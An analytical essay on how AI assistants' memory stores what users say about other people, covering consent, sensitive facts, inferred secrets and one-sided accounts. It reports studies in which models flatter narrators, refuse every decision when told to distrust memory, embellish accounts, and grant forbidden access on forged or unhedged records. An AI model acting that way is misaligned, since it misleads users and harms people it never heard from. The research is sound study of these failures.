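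An assistant's memory also changes how the company keeps and uses what a user said about someone. It condenses the user's words, brings them into unrelated conversations, and may keep them after the user has deleted the chat. But the same words often remain in the chat history, on the same servers, so anyone who objects to the company having them at all should object to the chat history as well.

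The argument fails at its premise about consent. If Maya needed everyone's consent, she would have to ask Priya whether an assistant may store Maya's suspicion that Priya is blocking her promotion, and asking would do more damage than the record. The company can't ask Priya on Maya's behalf either without revealing what Maya said. Other users mention small children, people who have died, and former partners they have good reason not to contact. Contextual integrity doesn't require such a strict rule, since it allows a cook to be properly told about Leo's allergy without his consent.

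Forgetting can also hurt the person the rule is supposed to protect. Leo is the obvious example, but a cousin hiding from a violent ex-husband is a harder one. An assistant that remembers nobody must learn her address can keep it out of a group invitation, while one that has forgotten may include it. Her case is harder because the record that protects her would also do the most harm if the wrong person saw it.

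Under a weaker rule that survives these objections, an assistant may keep what the mentioned person would accept if they understood how it would be kept and used. Leo would accept, and Daniel probably wouldn't, even without giving sensitive facts the extra weight they deserve. Priya wouldn't either, though she arguably shouldn't get to decide what Maya may think about her. But in practice, either the user or the model has to guess what these people would accept.

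### Leaving the judgement to users

Makers of home cameras mostly leave bystanders' privacy to users. Liu and colleagues read the privacy policies of 20 video doorbells and smart cameras and found that some vendors acknowledge bystanders, but only in disclaimers that make the device's owner responsible for them.

Research on apps suggests that users put a low price on other people's privacy. In *Using Conjoint Analysis to Investigate the Value of Interdependent Privacy*, Pu and Grossklags (2015) asked participants to choose between social apps that differed in several features, including whether they collected information about the user's friends. The researchers then worked out from these choices what each feature was worth to participants. Keeping all their friends' full profiles from the app was worth $1.56 to participants when the app didn't need the data, and $0.98 when it did. For basic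 profiles, the figures were $0.23 and $0.07. None of these valuations came to more than three cents per friend, based on how many online friends participants said they had. Penn State, where the research took place, reported that people worry much more about app developers getting their own data than their friends' data.

These figures don't show that Maya would sell Daniel's secret for three cents, because most online friends are acquaintances, the data were profiles rather than a diagnosis, and nobody in the study had promised to keep anything quiet. The difference between $1.56 and $0.98 may be more informative than the amounts. People minded more about sharing their friends' full profiles when the app had no use for them, which is roughly what one would expect from contextual integrity. Pu and Grossklags followed this up in *Valuating Friends’ Privacy* with four versions of the choice,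 varying whether the app needed the data and whether the sharing was anonymous.

The concern also varies between countries. Petronio and Child describe a comparison of social media users in which protecting other people's privacy mattered more to the Chinese participants, while the Americans were more concerned with their own.

People may also neglect others' privacy without being indifferent to it. In *Your Data Is My Data*, Kamleitner and Mitchell (2019) observe that everyone holds personal information about others, and argue that protecting it takes three steps. A person has to realise that data are moving, recognise that somebody else has a stake in them, and then respect that stake. With assistant memory, people can fail at the first step, because a user who doesn't know that the system has written a record can't recognise or respect anyone's stake in it. Somewhat encouragingly, Franz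 and Benlian found that people on online platforms disclosed less about others once they were more aware of the consequences.

One of Chiu and Foote's interviewees had a rule of telling the chatbot nothing about anyone that would be upsetting to say to that person's face. This is a decent rule for gossip, but it wouldn't protect Daniel, because Maya would happily discuss his illness with him, and it is their parents who mustn't hear about it.

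### Leaving the judgement to the model

Even if users often don't notice that Daniel has a stake, the model might. Hussain, Vincent and colleagues (2026) describe *IDP-Bench* as the first test of whether language models understand interdependent privacy. It uses 97 short, model-written scenarios, each involving information about several people. In one, a social worker wants to post about the good her work does, and her files contain group photos and chats with five clients. The model under test reads the scenario with a vague instruction to share something, then answers nine questions, each in five wordings. The questions include who is involved, whether others co-own the information, and whether sharing it would be appropriate.

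Hussain and colleagues tested eight open models, six from the Qwen2.5 family and two from Llama 3.1. The largest Qwen model wrote the scenarios, and it and the larger Llama model marked all the answers, including their own. Six of the eight models scored above 90% at recognising that the information was co-owned, but seven scored below about 74% at naming the secondary subjects, meaning everyone affected besides the main person. Five scored about 77% or less at judging whether sharing was appropriate, while the two largest Qwen models scored between 91% and 96%.

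The high scores are less impressive than they look, because the correct answer is always "yes" to co-ownership and "no" to sharing. A model that refused to share anything about anybody would get full marks on the sharing question, so the benchmark can't detect a model that is too cautious. It also has no case like Leo's, in which telling the caterer is the right thing to do.

Hussain and colleagues tested this concern after reviewers raised it. If models were reasoning from who would be exposed, they should judge sharing more accurately in the scenarios where they named those people correctly. But accuracy rose by at most one point when a model had named everyone correctly in all five wordings, and by six or seven points when it had correctly said what the sharing would reveal. Hussain and colleagues suggest that the models may be drawing on a general awareness of privacy norms, though a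 habit of saying no would fit the results about as well.

In a smaller check in the same paper, the smallest Qwen model answered every sharing question correctly for 17 extra scenarios written by a different model. But it denied every time that the information was co-owned, and it named the other people correctly in only about a third of cases. It can't have said no to sharing because it understood whose privacy was at stake.

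Hussain and colleagues also gave the models a questionnaire that other researchers designed to measure how much people value others' privacy. One of its 13 statements is that it is important to ask before recording someone. Five of the eight models averaged above 6.6 out of 7. Qwen2.5-7B had the second-highest score, 6.77, but did worst on the sharing question in the main test, approving the sharing in more than a third of its answers.

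All eight models date from 2024, and the assistants people use in late 2026 run on much stronger ones, so the scores are weak evidence of how ChatGPT or Claude would do today. A more important limitation is that the test covers sharing information with other people, whereas a memory system has to decide whether to keep it. A useful test of that decision would include many cases where the system should keep the record, because a system that learned only to refuse would drop Leo's allergy along with Daniel's diagnosis.

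## Sensitive facts about friends and family

People call a fact about a friend sensitive for at least three reasons. It may be a private kind of fact, about health, sexuality, immigration status or crime. The friend may have shared it in confidence. Or it could hurt the friend if the wrong person learned it. Daniel's diagnosis meets all three criteria, but other facts often meet only one or two. A memory system that applies only one criterion will keep some facts it shouldn't and drop others that people need.

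### Kind, promise and harm

The kind of fact is the easiest thing to check. A model can recognise a diagnosis or a conviction in a sentence without knowing anything else about the person, and a company can publish its list of sensitive topics in advance. EU data protection law also uses such a list. But a list is only a rough guide to which facts could hurt someone if stored. It includes Leo's allergy, which is harmless to store, but leaves out the address of the cousin hiding from her violent ex-husband.

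A promise to keep a fact secret is harder to detect because it isn't part of the fact itself. Suppose a friend tells Maya that he is going to propose to his girlfriend in June. No list of sensitive topics would include that, and it would do no harm if a stranger found out, but he still expects Maya to keep it secret. The assistant has this information only if she mentions it, and she has little reason to when asking for a photographer recommendation.

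The harm a fact can do depends on who learns it. A man's sexuality may be no secret at his office and still put him in danger when he visits his parents. Judging facts by who might learn them comes closest to what people care about, but a system needs a lot of information to do it. For example, it can't identify a cousin's address as dangerous to reveal unless it has a record that she is hiding.

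When the tests disagree, the risk of harm should usually take priority, and the kind of fact should only prompt a closer look. A promise still matters when no harm follows, because Maya's friend could fairly complain if his plan came out, even if his girlfriend laughed about it. All three tests consider what happens if a fact gets out, but for Leo the bigger danger is that the assistant forgets.

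### What the providers' rules cover

The companies' published rules mostly go by the kind of fact. OpenAI describes its practice in two places: its main help page on memory, and OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT*, a help page about a yearly summary of a user's chats. The rule for Gemini appears in the questions and answers that accompany Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). The French company Mistral, whose assistant is named Vibe, explains its own rule in Mistral AI's *What is the Memories feature?*

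| Company | As of | Rule on sensitive matters | Whose information the wording names |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, memory page | 29 October 2026 | "Sensitive information can appear in Memory if you share it" | Nobody's in particular |
| OpenAI, yearly summary page | September 2026 | ChatGPT is "trained not to proactively remember sensitive information" unless the user asks | Nobody's in particular |
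| Anthropic | 23 November 2026 | By default, no topics "like your health, race, ethnicity, religious beliefs" | The user's |
| Google | 26 October 2026 | Gemini "may use sensitive info that you provided in your chats" | Whatever the user provided |
| Microsoft | August 2026 | Copilot "does not remember demographic or other sensitive data" | The user's, where the page gives examples |
| Meta | March 2026 | "Certain topics", which Meta doesn't name, may need an explicit request | The user's |
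| Mistral AI | Undated | Vibe may remember health data if it seems useful later, but saves nothing it has inferred | The user's |

None of these rules provides separately for people the user mentions. Google comes closest when it says, elsewhere in the same document, that it processes "personal data about others" that users have given it, for instance when someone asks for a summary of an email from a named contact. But that passage gives Google's legal grounds for answering the request and sets no limit on what Gemini remembers. Google also asks users to get permission before recording people in a live chat, and Microsoft asks them not to share images of others without consent, but most of what Maya passes on about her family is text.

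Microsoft has the strictest rule. It says it filters potentially sensitive content out of past conversations before using them to personalise answers. It makes an exception for Copilot Health, an optional feature that uses information from the user's own health profile. If the filter works by topic, it should catch both Daniel's diagnosis and Leo's allergy, regardless of the wording about "your" attributes.

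OpenAI's two statements are compatible, because one describes what the company trains ChatGPT to do and the other warns that sensitive details can end up in memory anyway. Garimella found such details in the downloads he analysed. GPT-5 classed 84 memories, belonging to 46 users, as highly sensitive, a category that covered mental-health crises, addiction, immigration status, domestic violence and similar matters. Garimella also found 23 medical records, and every one he spot-checked included specific details such as drug names and doses. These numbers are small compared with 12,112 memories, and they don't distinguish facts about users from facts about the people they mention. ChatGPT may also follow its training better now than when these users donated their data.

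### A secret that nobody typed

Even a perfect topic filter would miss some secrets. Suppose Maya's friend Nora is ten weeks pregnant and has told only Maya, who promised to keep it secret. Maya never mentions the pregnancy to her AI assistant. One week she asks for a good alcohol-free cocktail because Nora has stopped drinking wine. The next week she asks for a restaurant that serves cooked food instead of sushi, again for Nora. Later she asks for birthday present ideas for Nora, who has gone off coffee and is asleep by nine. Each remark is harmless on its own, but anyone who read all three would guess that Nora is pregnant.

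*Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MemJoin, a test of this problem with 288 synthetic cases. Each case has four or five short conversations, three or four weeks apart, and then an ordinary request seven weeks after the last one. In one case, an early conversation explains that "Wickerway Circuit" is a neighbourhood centre's repayment schedule for people behind on their rent. Later conversations tie that name to the user's next payment and give its date. The user then asks for a message to a letting office about changing a payment date. The office doesn't need to know about the centre's schedule, but a model that has all the earlier conversations may mention it in the message. Three language models checked that no single conversation gave the secret away, and at least two of them had to be able to work it out from the whole history.

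Yang and colleagues tested six memory systems on these cases. The same small model, Qwen3.5-9B, wrote all the answers and was told not to volunteer private facts the task didn't need. They ran each request three times and counted a case as a disclosure only if at least two answers gave the whole secret (the service, the place and the date) and tied it to the right person. The model disclosed the secret in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases with the six memory systems, in 22.9% when it read the full history instead, and in none when it had no history.

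LangMem had the lowest disclosure rate, but it delivered all three facts to the model in only 60% of trials, so the secret often went undisclosed because part of it was missing. The lower rates therefore don't show that memory systems protect sensitive facts. A-Mem had the highest rate, with 40 disclosed cases, and in 15 of those the model had not disclosed the secret when it read the full history. Storing and retrieving the facts in a new form can apparently make a secret easier for the model to state.

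Disclosures depended on the connections between records as well as the facts in them. In 207 cases, Yang and colleagues replaced the names and codes that records shared with labels that differed from record to record, leaving the service, place and date visible. Disclosures fell from 16.4% to 7.7% with A-Mem and from 15.0% to 1.9% with another system, MemGPT. A stronger privacy warning reduced disclosures with MemGPT but made no clear difference with A-Mem. Masking the personal details stopped disclosures in both systems, but with A-Mem the share of tasks completed fell from about 20% to 5%. Using a second model to check each answer before release almost eliminated disclosures without lowering task completion, but that model had information about what each task permitted, which a real assistant would have to guess.

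These percentages aren't estimates for ChatGPT or Claude, because all the models that wrote answers were much smaller than the ones behind those products. More capable models might disclose less or more. The larger of two Gemma models disclosed less than the smaller one, but Qwen3.8-27B disclosed more when it reasoned before answering. Language models graded the results, without systematic human checks.

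MemJoin's cases also concern the user's own secrets, so applying the result to Nora is an inference. It seems reasonable, because her name would connect Maya's remarks as the shared codes do. The word "pregnant" would also be enough to reveal Nora's secret, without a place and a date. But the model can connect facts about Nora only if Maya makes clear whom she means, whereas facts about Maya all belong to the account holder. If Maya writes "a friend" one week and "N." the next, the model may never connect the two remarks.

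A filter that checks each record as the system saves it wouldn't solve this. Mistral's rule against saving inferences wouldn't either, because a model can draw the inference later, when it answers.

Users can also give a secret away by refusing to talk about it. Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, simulated 300 users, each modelled on a respondent to a US Census Bureau survey, in 80 conversations with an assistant. When the assistant could consult its memory, it often treated earlier details or its own guesses as established in its answers, and the users confirmed them or didn't correct them. The assistant then recorded these details in its summaries, although it had been instructed to record only what the user had said. In runs where users tried not to reveal their attributes, uninsured users were 14 percentage points more likely than insured users to decline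 to discuss health insurance. A refusal then shifted the model's next guess towards "not insured".

Kaneko and colleagues studied facts about users too, but Maya could face the same problem. If the assistant asks whether the trip is before Nora's due date, Maya can't easily correct it or decline to answer without revealing something. In the simulations, instructing the assistant not to state or assume personal attributes reduced correct guesses to about the level without memory and preserved most of the gain in answer quality. A similar instruction could cover the people users mention, though the simulations didn't test that.

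Access to a user's email makes such inferences easier, because some of the clues can come from the person mentioned. Nora may write to Maya that she can't travel after August, and an assistant that can read Maya's email can combine that with Maya's requests. Chen and colleagues list sensitive inferences about non-users as one of the consequences when an assistant comes to involve people other than its user.

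Ordinary details can also reveal whose secret it is, and identifying a user often identifies their spouse as well. Garimella gives the example of a user from Berlin who is a senior data engineer at SAP and whose wife Maria is pregnant with their second child. He writes that these facts together would probably be enough to find the couple in two LinkedIn searches. GPT-5 rated 83% of the 577 users with at least three memories as being at medium risk of identification.

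### A relative in a suicidal crisis

Suppose a man writes that his sister has texted him goodbye and may have taken pills. The assistant can tell him to call an ambulance based on that message alone. Memory matters three weeks later, when he writes that she hasn't answered her phone all day. An assistant that has forgotten the first conversation might suggest that she is busy. He would have to explain again while frightened, which could delay help for her.

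If the assistant keeps the record, most of the harm also falls on her. She may recover and not want her brother's account to describe her as suicidal for years. The record could affect advice on unrelated matters, such as whether to lend her money or let her look after his children. If she made him promise to tell no one, that promise should count for little during the crisis but for more once she is safe. Dating the record and deleting it after some months unless he renews it would keep most of the benefit.

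According to its memory page, OpenAI may use limited context for safety in "rare, high-risk situations", even when a user has switched memory off or opened a temporary chat. OpenAI doesn't make clear whether a relative's crisis would qualify. If it would, there would be less reason to keep such a crisis in ordinary memory.

### A child's diagnosis

A mother who regularly asks for help with her autistic seven-year-old has a strong reason to want the assistant to remember him. If it forgets, she has to repeat his history every time she asks for help writing to the school, and when she is tired she will probably leave things out and get worse advice. Parents normally know this kind of information and share it on a child's behalf, and he hasn't told her anything in confidence.

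The harm to the child comes later. By fifteen he may have firm views about who should know, and his mother's account may hold eight years of school reports and notes on his meltdowns that he has never seen. Doctors may also have revised the diagnosis. Most of the practical value is in details such as his need for warning before plans change and his dislike of the noisy school canteen. The assistant could keep those details up to date and discard its notes on individual incidents.

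If Claude's default against storing "your health" also covers the health of a user's child, a mother who wants Claude to remember her son's health would have to turn on the setting for sensitive topics. Claude would then notify her each time it saved something on one of those topics. But according to Anthropic, a single setting covers the whole group, so Claude could also save that her brother has depression. She would have to notice that record and delete it herself. If she turned the setting off, Claude would delete her son's record along with the rest.

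### A survivor's record of abuse

Over several months, a woman tells her assistant that her partner pushed her on a certain date, took her keys one night, and threatened to keep the children. These facts about him are a sensitive type of information because some of them describe crimes. A rule that used topic to decide which facts about other people to protect would therefore protect him.

Forgetting the incidents would harm her and possibly her children. A single incident may look minor, but a dated series shows a pattern, both to her and to a court if she asks for protection. If the assistant forgot, she would also have to tell the story from the beginning each time she wanted help.

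But keeping the record could harm her even more. If her partner knows her passcode, he could read what she has written and learn that she is planning to leave. He also has an interest in the record, because it contains an accusation he hasn't answered. It matters if the accusation is false, but the record can do him little harm while only she sees it.

Anthropic's fixed exclusions of criminal history and immigration status fit this case badly, though Claude does tell the user when they prevent it from saving something. A conviction for assault presumably counts as criminal history, but it is less clear whether her description of last night does. The immigration exclusion matters if her visa depends on her partner. The exclusions keep some dangerous facts out of an account that he might open, but they also take the decision about what to save away from the person with the most at stake.

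Assistant memory is a poor place for this record. She needs an account in her own words with exact dates, but memory systems write short notes and may later rewrite them. A note like "User's partner pushed her in March" would be of little use to a court. A document stored somewhere her partner can't reach would serve her better, and the assistant could help her write it in a chat that doesn't add to memory. The assistant should warn her about who else can open the account where she uses it, then leave the choice to her.

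### A friend's undisclosed pregnancy

Almost nothing is lost if the assistant forgets Nora's pregnancy, because Maya knows about it and can ask for an alcohol-free menu herself. If the assistant remembers it, Nora could lose the chance to tell people in her own time, or miss a promotion if her employer found out first. Where abortion is illegal, a record that she was pregnant might also become evidence against her if the pregnancy ended early.

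The record could also become false in a painful way. OpenAI's memory system rewrites a planned trip as a past one once the date has passed. If it treated a pregnancy the same way, "Nora is due in October" could become "Nora had a baby in October", even if she had miscarried in May. If Maya then asked for birthday present ideas for Nora, she might get suggestions for a new mother.

One compromise would be to store what a person needs and leave out the reason. This works fairly well for Daniel, because "finds big family evenings hard" helps Maya plan a visit and reveals little to a stranger. It fails for Nora, because most people would infer from "no alcohol or raw fish until October" that she is pregnant. Storing nothing about the change in her diet would be safer, but the assistant would have to work out that she is pregnant to see why.

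## One-sided accounts stored as facts

When Maya tells her assistant that she thinks Priya is blocking her promotion, she is describing both herself and Priya. Maya knows best how she feels, but she is poorly placed to know what Priya is doing, because managers usually settle promotions in meetings Maya doesn't attend. Priya may have argued for her and lost, or the company may have frozen promotions this year.

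A witness's testimony is evidence, sometimes very good evidence, but it doesn't settle a question about someone who hasn't answered. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on using language models for legal decisions, explains that a decision-maker who reaches a conclusion before hearing one of the parties can't give a fair hearing. An assistant isn't a court and isn't expected to contact Priya, but it will never hear her side, which is a good reason to store "Maya feels blocked by Priya" rather than "Priya is blocking Maya's promotion".

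### How the words "I think" disappear

The change can happen gradually, as in this invented sequence:

1. Maya types, "I think Priya is blocking my promotion. She gave the Lisbon project to Tom."
2. Extraction leaves "User thinks her manager, Priya, is blocking her promotion." Maya's reason is gone, so nobody reading the record can judge how good it was.
3. Two weeks later Maya mentions that Priya has moved their meeting again, and extraction adds "Priya often reschedules meetings with user."
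4. Consolidation merges the two records into "User's manager, Priya, is blocking her promotion and avoids meeting her." The word "thinks" has dropped out, and a crowded calendar has turned into avoidance.
5. In spring Maya asks for help answering Priya's comments on a report. Retrieval adds the merged record to the model's input, and the model drafts a guarded reply to what may have been friendly advice.

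Nobody has lied, and each line is a more or less fair summary of what came before, so a check on single steps could easily miss the problem. In the audit by Dash and colleagues, for example, a distortion already in the store could count as support for the next record.

### Kwon's experiments

*Manufactured Confidence*, by the independent researcher Kwon (2026), reports the closest test of this process. A user mentioned in passing that a colleague named Alice had become an administrator, though Alice was only allowed to view files. A memory product stored the remark, and a model later read the record and decided whether to grant Alice's requests for access, deny them, or pass them to a human.

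Two memory products that rewrite conversations, mem0 and LangMem, stored the claim as a plain statement for all five phrasings that Kwon tried. In one message, a user mentioned a broken coffee machine, wrote that Alice had "made admin last Friday", and said goodbye. The mem0 record read "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026." A third store, which kept each message word for word, never turned the claim into a plain statement.

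Kwon describes the original remarks as hedged, but they were mostly just casual, and none contained wording like "probably" or "I think". The scoring also counted a record as rewritten if it no longer showed who had made the remark. The word-for-word store put "user:" in front of every message, so its records could hardly count as rewritten. The result therefore shows that the two products omit who said something, but it is weaker evidence that they turn tentative remarks into statements of fact.

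A smaller test of a fourth product, Zep, did use explicit hedges, with twelve invented people. Zep never stored "probably an admin" as a flat fact, but it did store claims that began "rumor has it" as flat facts in 11 of 12 cases. When a claim was attributed to somebody, it dropped the attribution in all 12. Maya's "I think" is partly a hedge and partly an attribution, so this test doesn't show whether it would be kept.

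Kwon then skipped the memory products and gave five models the same false claim in different wordings:

| How the record put the claim | Requests wrongly granted, by model |
|---|---|
| "Alice's clearance is admin" | 81% |
| The same claim with "a user states" | 47% to 81% |
| The same claim from a forged "system of record" | 81% |
| "Alice is probably an admin" | 0% to 40% |
| "Rumor has it Alice is an admin" | 0% to 40% |
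| A hedge combined with "a user thinks" | 0% |
| "Recorded but never verified" | 0% to 1% |

The 81% was effectively the maximum, since the models granted everything a real administrator could have asked for. Naming the user as the source made little or no difference to four of the five models, whereas a hedge made a large difference to all five. "Reportedly" was an exception. In a further test, four of the models obeyed statements hedged with "reportedly" exactly as they obeyed flat statements. In 18 of its 19 grants on "reportedly", Claude Sonnet remarked on the weak evidence before granting access.

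Such errors can also hurt the person in the record. When Kwon reversed the facts, so that Alice was an administrator but the memory recorded that she wasn't, the three models tested refused all her legitimate requests. A false record about Priya could hurt her too, for instance if Maya asked for help writing feedback on her manager.

The findings fit Maya's case only loosely. One person ran the study on small sets of invented cases, and every case had a right answer that could be found in a company directory. None involved a quarrel or a motive. The wording also had less effect in a second task, where the models approved expenses against a budget. There, a hedge combined with "a user thinks" made no difference to two of the five models. Stronger models may do better, since GPT-5.4 discounted nearly all the hedged claims, including rumours.

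### Whose word the system protects

*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, August 2026), a larger study, examined what happens when an assistant's memory doesn't record who said something. The researchers wrote 350 pairs of conversation histories. In one history of each pair, the user stated a claim, such as living in Seattle. In the other, the same claim came from a source the user hadn't endorsed, such as an outside report or the assistant's own suggestion. Seven models then wrote memories from these histories under seven sets of instructions, most of them adapted from real products.

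Of the 49 combinations, 48 stored some unendorsed claims as though the user had approved them. The other avoided this only by storing none of those claims. On average, the systems left out 74.0% of the unendorsed claims, stored 8.2% as unendorsed, and stored 17.8% as approved. About two thirds of the unendorsed claims they stored were therefore wrongly recorded as approved.

Zhan and colleagues also measured how models acted on such records. When the text no longer showed the source, models took a forbidden action in 50.3% of cases, about as often as when the user had authorised it. Naming the source in the sentence reduced this only to 40.5%. Adding a separate label for the claim's authority reduced it to 5.8%, or to 2.7% when the sentence also named the source. In a complete system that assigned the labels automatically, forbidden actions fell from 16.9% to zero, with no drop in the number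 of legitimate tasks completed.

This is encouraging for users but does little for the people they mention. Under the study's rules, anything the user says directly gets the highest label. The rules protect Maya from a stranger's claim about where she lives, but they would also label her suspicion about Priya fully authorised. That label makes sense for Maya's own instructions and preferences. For claims about Priya, it would also have to show whom the claim is about, which the study didn't test.

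### Models already tend to side with the narrator

Memory matters more here because models mostly don't read complaints sceptically. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used 1,591 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, all by posters the forum had cleared. GPT-4o rewrote each story from the other person's side. A consistent model should clear only one of the two narrators, but the 11 models cleared both in 48% of cases on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 15% and GPT-5 in 22%.

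The same models accepted both narrators' framing of the story in 76% of cases when they answered freely. GPT-5 did so in 81% of cases, even though its verdicts were fairly good. A model can apparently give a balanced verdict when forced to choose and still assume the narrator's premises are true when giving ordinary advice, which is what Maya would get.

These models are now old, and newer assistants may well be better at judging quarrels. Wang (2026), in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, repeated the test with DeepSeek R1, which reasons before it answers, and found that it sided with both narrators less often. *The Moral Cost of Agreement* also suggests that the tendency depends on the context and subject. But neither result shows that newer assistants question a user's framing.

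Models also rarely leave a motive open. *What Did They Mean?* (2026) examined 72 answers to ambiguous situations among friends, dates, teachers and colleagues. Only 9 kept the ambiguity. The rest settled on what was happening, what the other person meant or what the user should do, and different models confidently gave incompatible explanations. Models sided with the narrator more often when the account was in the first person. If Priya moved a meeting because of a calendar clash and Maya asked three assistants why, she might get three different, confident explanations.

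One-sided answers can affect how people treat each other. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds.

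People who got the endorsing replies rated themselves 62% and 43% more in the right in the imagined disputes, and 25% more in the real ones. Their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship was 28% and 21% lower in the imagined disputes, and 10% lower in the real ones. The endorsing replies were also less likely to mention the other person's perspective. The real disputes are probably the best guide to Maya's case, and they showed the smallest effects. The comparison replies disapproved of the user, so some of the gap may come from that criticism. The researchers measured intentions straight after the exchange, and nobody knows whether the participants made up with anyone later.

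### What memory adds

Each of these experiments on disputes used a single conversation. An assistant with memory reads each new complaint alongside what it has stored about the same person, which could make its picture of that person worse in several ways.

Maya asks for help with Priya only when something has gone wrong, so even if every record is true, together they describe Priya on her worst days. The records also all come from Maya. Five complaints in a profile may be five retellings of the Lisbon decision, even though they look like a pattern that several people have confirmed.

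People also seldom tell the assistant that a quarrel is over. In Kwon's tests, the two rewriting products updated Alice's record when the user corrected it in the same session. When the user never mentioned the change, both products kept the old claim without marking it as out of date. If Priya recommends Maya for promotion in June, the assistant may still write guarded emails to her in July.

Finally, the assistant can repeat Maya's opinion to her as if it were independent. The philosopher Lucy Osler, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn’t Always a Good Thing*, says chatbots build a narrative about users and feed it back as though it were fact. If Maya reads "given that Priya has been holding you back", she may not recognise her own words from October. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants often called the endorsing chatbot "objective" or "fair"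 even when it only echoed them.

The steps in this process have very different support:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Memory systems drop who made a claim | Shown in constructed tests |
| Models act on a firmly worded record | Shown for access and spending decisions, inferred for personal disputes |
| Models favour whoever tells the story | Shown in single conversations, mostly with older models |
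| One-sided replies make people less willing to repair a conflict | Shown for intentions, in single conversations |
| A stored complaint makes the model read the next one less charitably | Inferred |
| That reading produces a harsher record | Inferred, though Kaneko and colleagues simulated a similar loop with facts about users |
| The relationship suffers over months | Inferred |

The most important question is whether stored complaints about someone make a model interpret that person's behavior less charitably. This would be easy to test by giving a model the same ambiguous story with and without earlier complaints in memory and comparing its explanations. PersistBench, a benchmark for long-term memory, tests a related effect, which is whether stored memories make models agree with users too readily.

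Memory could also help Priya. An assistant that had stored Priya's praise for Maya in March could remind Maya of it in October, when she had forgotten it. This would only work if Maya had mentioned the praise and the system had selected it for storage.

### Facts stored under the wrong name

A memory system can also file a true fact under the wrong person, as in Loomba and Leong's gluten example. Hindustan Times describes a parent who asks about ADHD symptoms for a child. When the parent asks for productivity advice weeks later, the chatbot may respond as if the parent had attention difficulties. Google has described a hypothetical case in which a father's many golf-course pictures led its system to infer that he was keen on golf, although he only went because of his son.

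An assistant can easily attribute one person's information to another. People often ask about a symptom without saying whose it is, and a system that writes most of its records about "the user" may record the symptom as the user's. Even "I" is ambiguous on an account that two people share. If one partner gets help with a CV, the other may later get tips on changing jobs.

The parent gets odd advice, but the error affects the child too. His diagnosis is stored without his name, so a parent who checks what the assistant holds about him won't find it. Correcting the mistake can expose him further. If the parent says "I don't have ADHD", the assistant removes the false record, but the more natural correction, "that was about my son", creates an accurate record of a child's diagnosis. Recording who said something doesn't prevent this error, because the parent did ask the question. The record also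 has to show whom the information is about, and it should allow this to be marked as unknown.

### Should a confidant take the user's side?

Someone might object that Maya came to the assistant for support, and that she would soon stop confiding in a friend who answered every complaint with "have you thought about how Priya sees it?" Priya has friends of her own, and perhaps an assistant, so on this view Maya's assistant doesn't need to represent Priya.

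The objection is right about tone. People who have had a bad day may reasonably want sympathy before analysis, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge in *ELEPHANT* that validation can comfort people. But an assistant can sympathise with Maya, for example by saying "That sounds frustrating", without deciding what Priya intended. The accusation against Priya reaches next year's conversations only if the assistant stores it, and the assistant doesn't need to store it to comfort Maya tonight.

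The *ELEPHANT* paper points out that a friend who gives advice on a quarrel may consider everyone affected, because the friend belongs to the same community. Maya's colleague might have seen Priya defend her, or might have to sit beside Priya on Monday. An assistant has only Maya's version and no stake in the outcome.

Lawyers take their client's side, but they still need to check the client's account because the other side will. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) turned 461 court cases into simulated consultations, pairing what the client believed with what the court found. In an average case, the parties' beliefs were disputed on about 69% of the recorded facts. Models interviewed the client and wrote a legal memo. In a dispute over performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 covered 95% of the facts but correctly resolved only 10%, because it followed the client's theory of unpaid wages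 without first checking whether the contract promised the bonus. Similarly, if Maya means to confront Priya, she needs to know which parts of her case are guesses.

### When doubt could harm someone reporting abuse

The objection to recording accounts as claims is much stronger when a woman tells her assistant that her partner pushed her. People may have disbelieved her before, and she would be insulted again every time she saw a record that read "user claims her partner pushed her." If she expects the assistant to doubt her, she may tell it less. An assistant that suggested considering her partner's side could put her in danger.

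But recording her words accurately doesn't require doubting them. "On 3 March, user said her partner pushed her against the door" states her account plainly and preserves more of it than "user's relationship is abusive". She also has much better grounds than Maya, because she saw and felt what happened, while Maya is guessing at a motive. A system that records certainty should record how sure the speaker was and how she knew, without adding a judgment of her honesty. Here the entry would be "certain, happened to her".

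An assistant doesn't need proof to help a user who says she is being abused. It can explain how to reach a shelter or plan a safe exit, because wrongly believing her would do little harm in that conversation and wrongly doubting her could do a great deal. A blanket warning not to trust stored accounts would be a bad idea. When Kwon told models to distrust the memory and decline any decision that depended on it, they declined every decision, including those where the memory was correct.

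Careful records may also protect a survivor's credibility. Some simulated clients in *DLawBench* gave short, evasive answers, as people do out of fear or shame. The model Kimi-K2.6 filled the gaps in one such client's account with a stronger story than the client had told. If an assistant did this to a survivor's account, her partner's lawyer could use the invented details to discredit the true ones.

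Her partner may also have an assistant, and he may tell it that she is unstable and makes things up. A system that stores every user's account as fact would store that too. Models in *ELEPHANT* often accepted both narrators' framing of the same conflict, so there is little reason to expect his assistant to recognize a false account. She is better off if it records these claims only as things he said.

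### Recording who said what, and how sure they were

With provenance, the record about Priya might read, "On 14 October, user said she thinks Priya is blocking her promotion, because a project went to a colleague." This is longer than the merged record but keeps the speaker, the date, the uncertainty and the reason. It may or may not change the assistant's behaviour, depending on details of wording that the experiments partly cover.

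Adding the word "unverified" next to a confident statement isn't enough. In Kwon's tests with mem0, models still wrongly granted 28% to 52% of requests with the tag, compared with 72% without it. Putting the uncertainty into the sentence itself worked better. When Kwon told the extraction model to keep any hedge or attribution and never to turn a tentative claim into a settled fact, wrong grants fell from 45% to 10%, and statements that users had made confidently stayed confident. The instruction adds almost no overhead, though the model still dropped some hedges.

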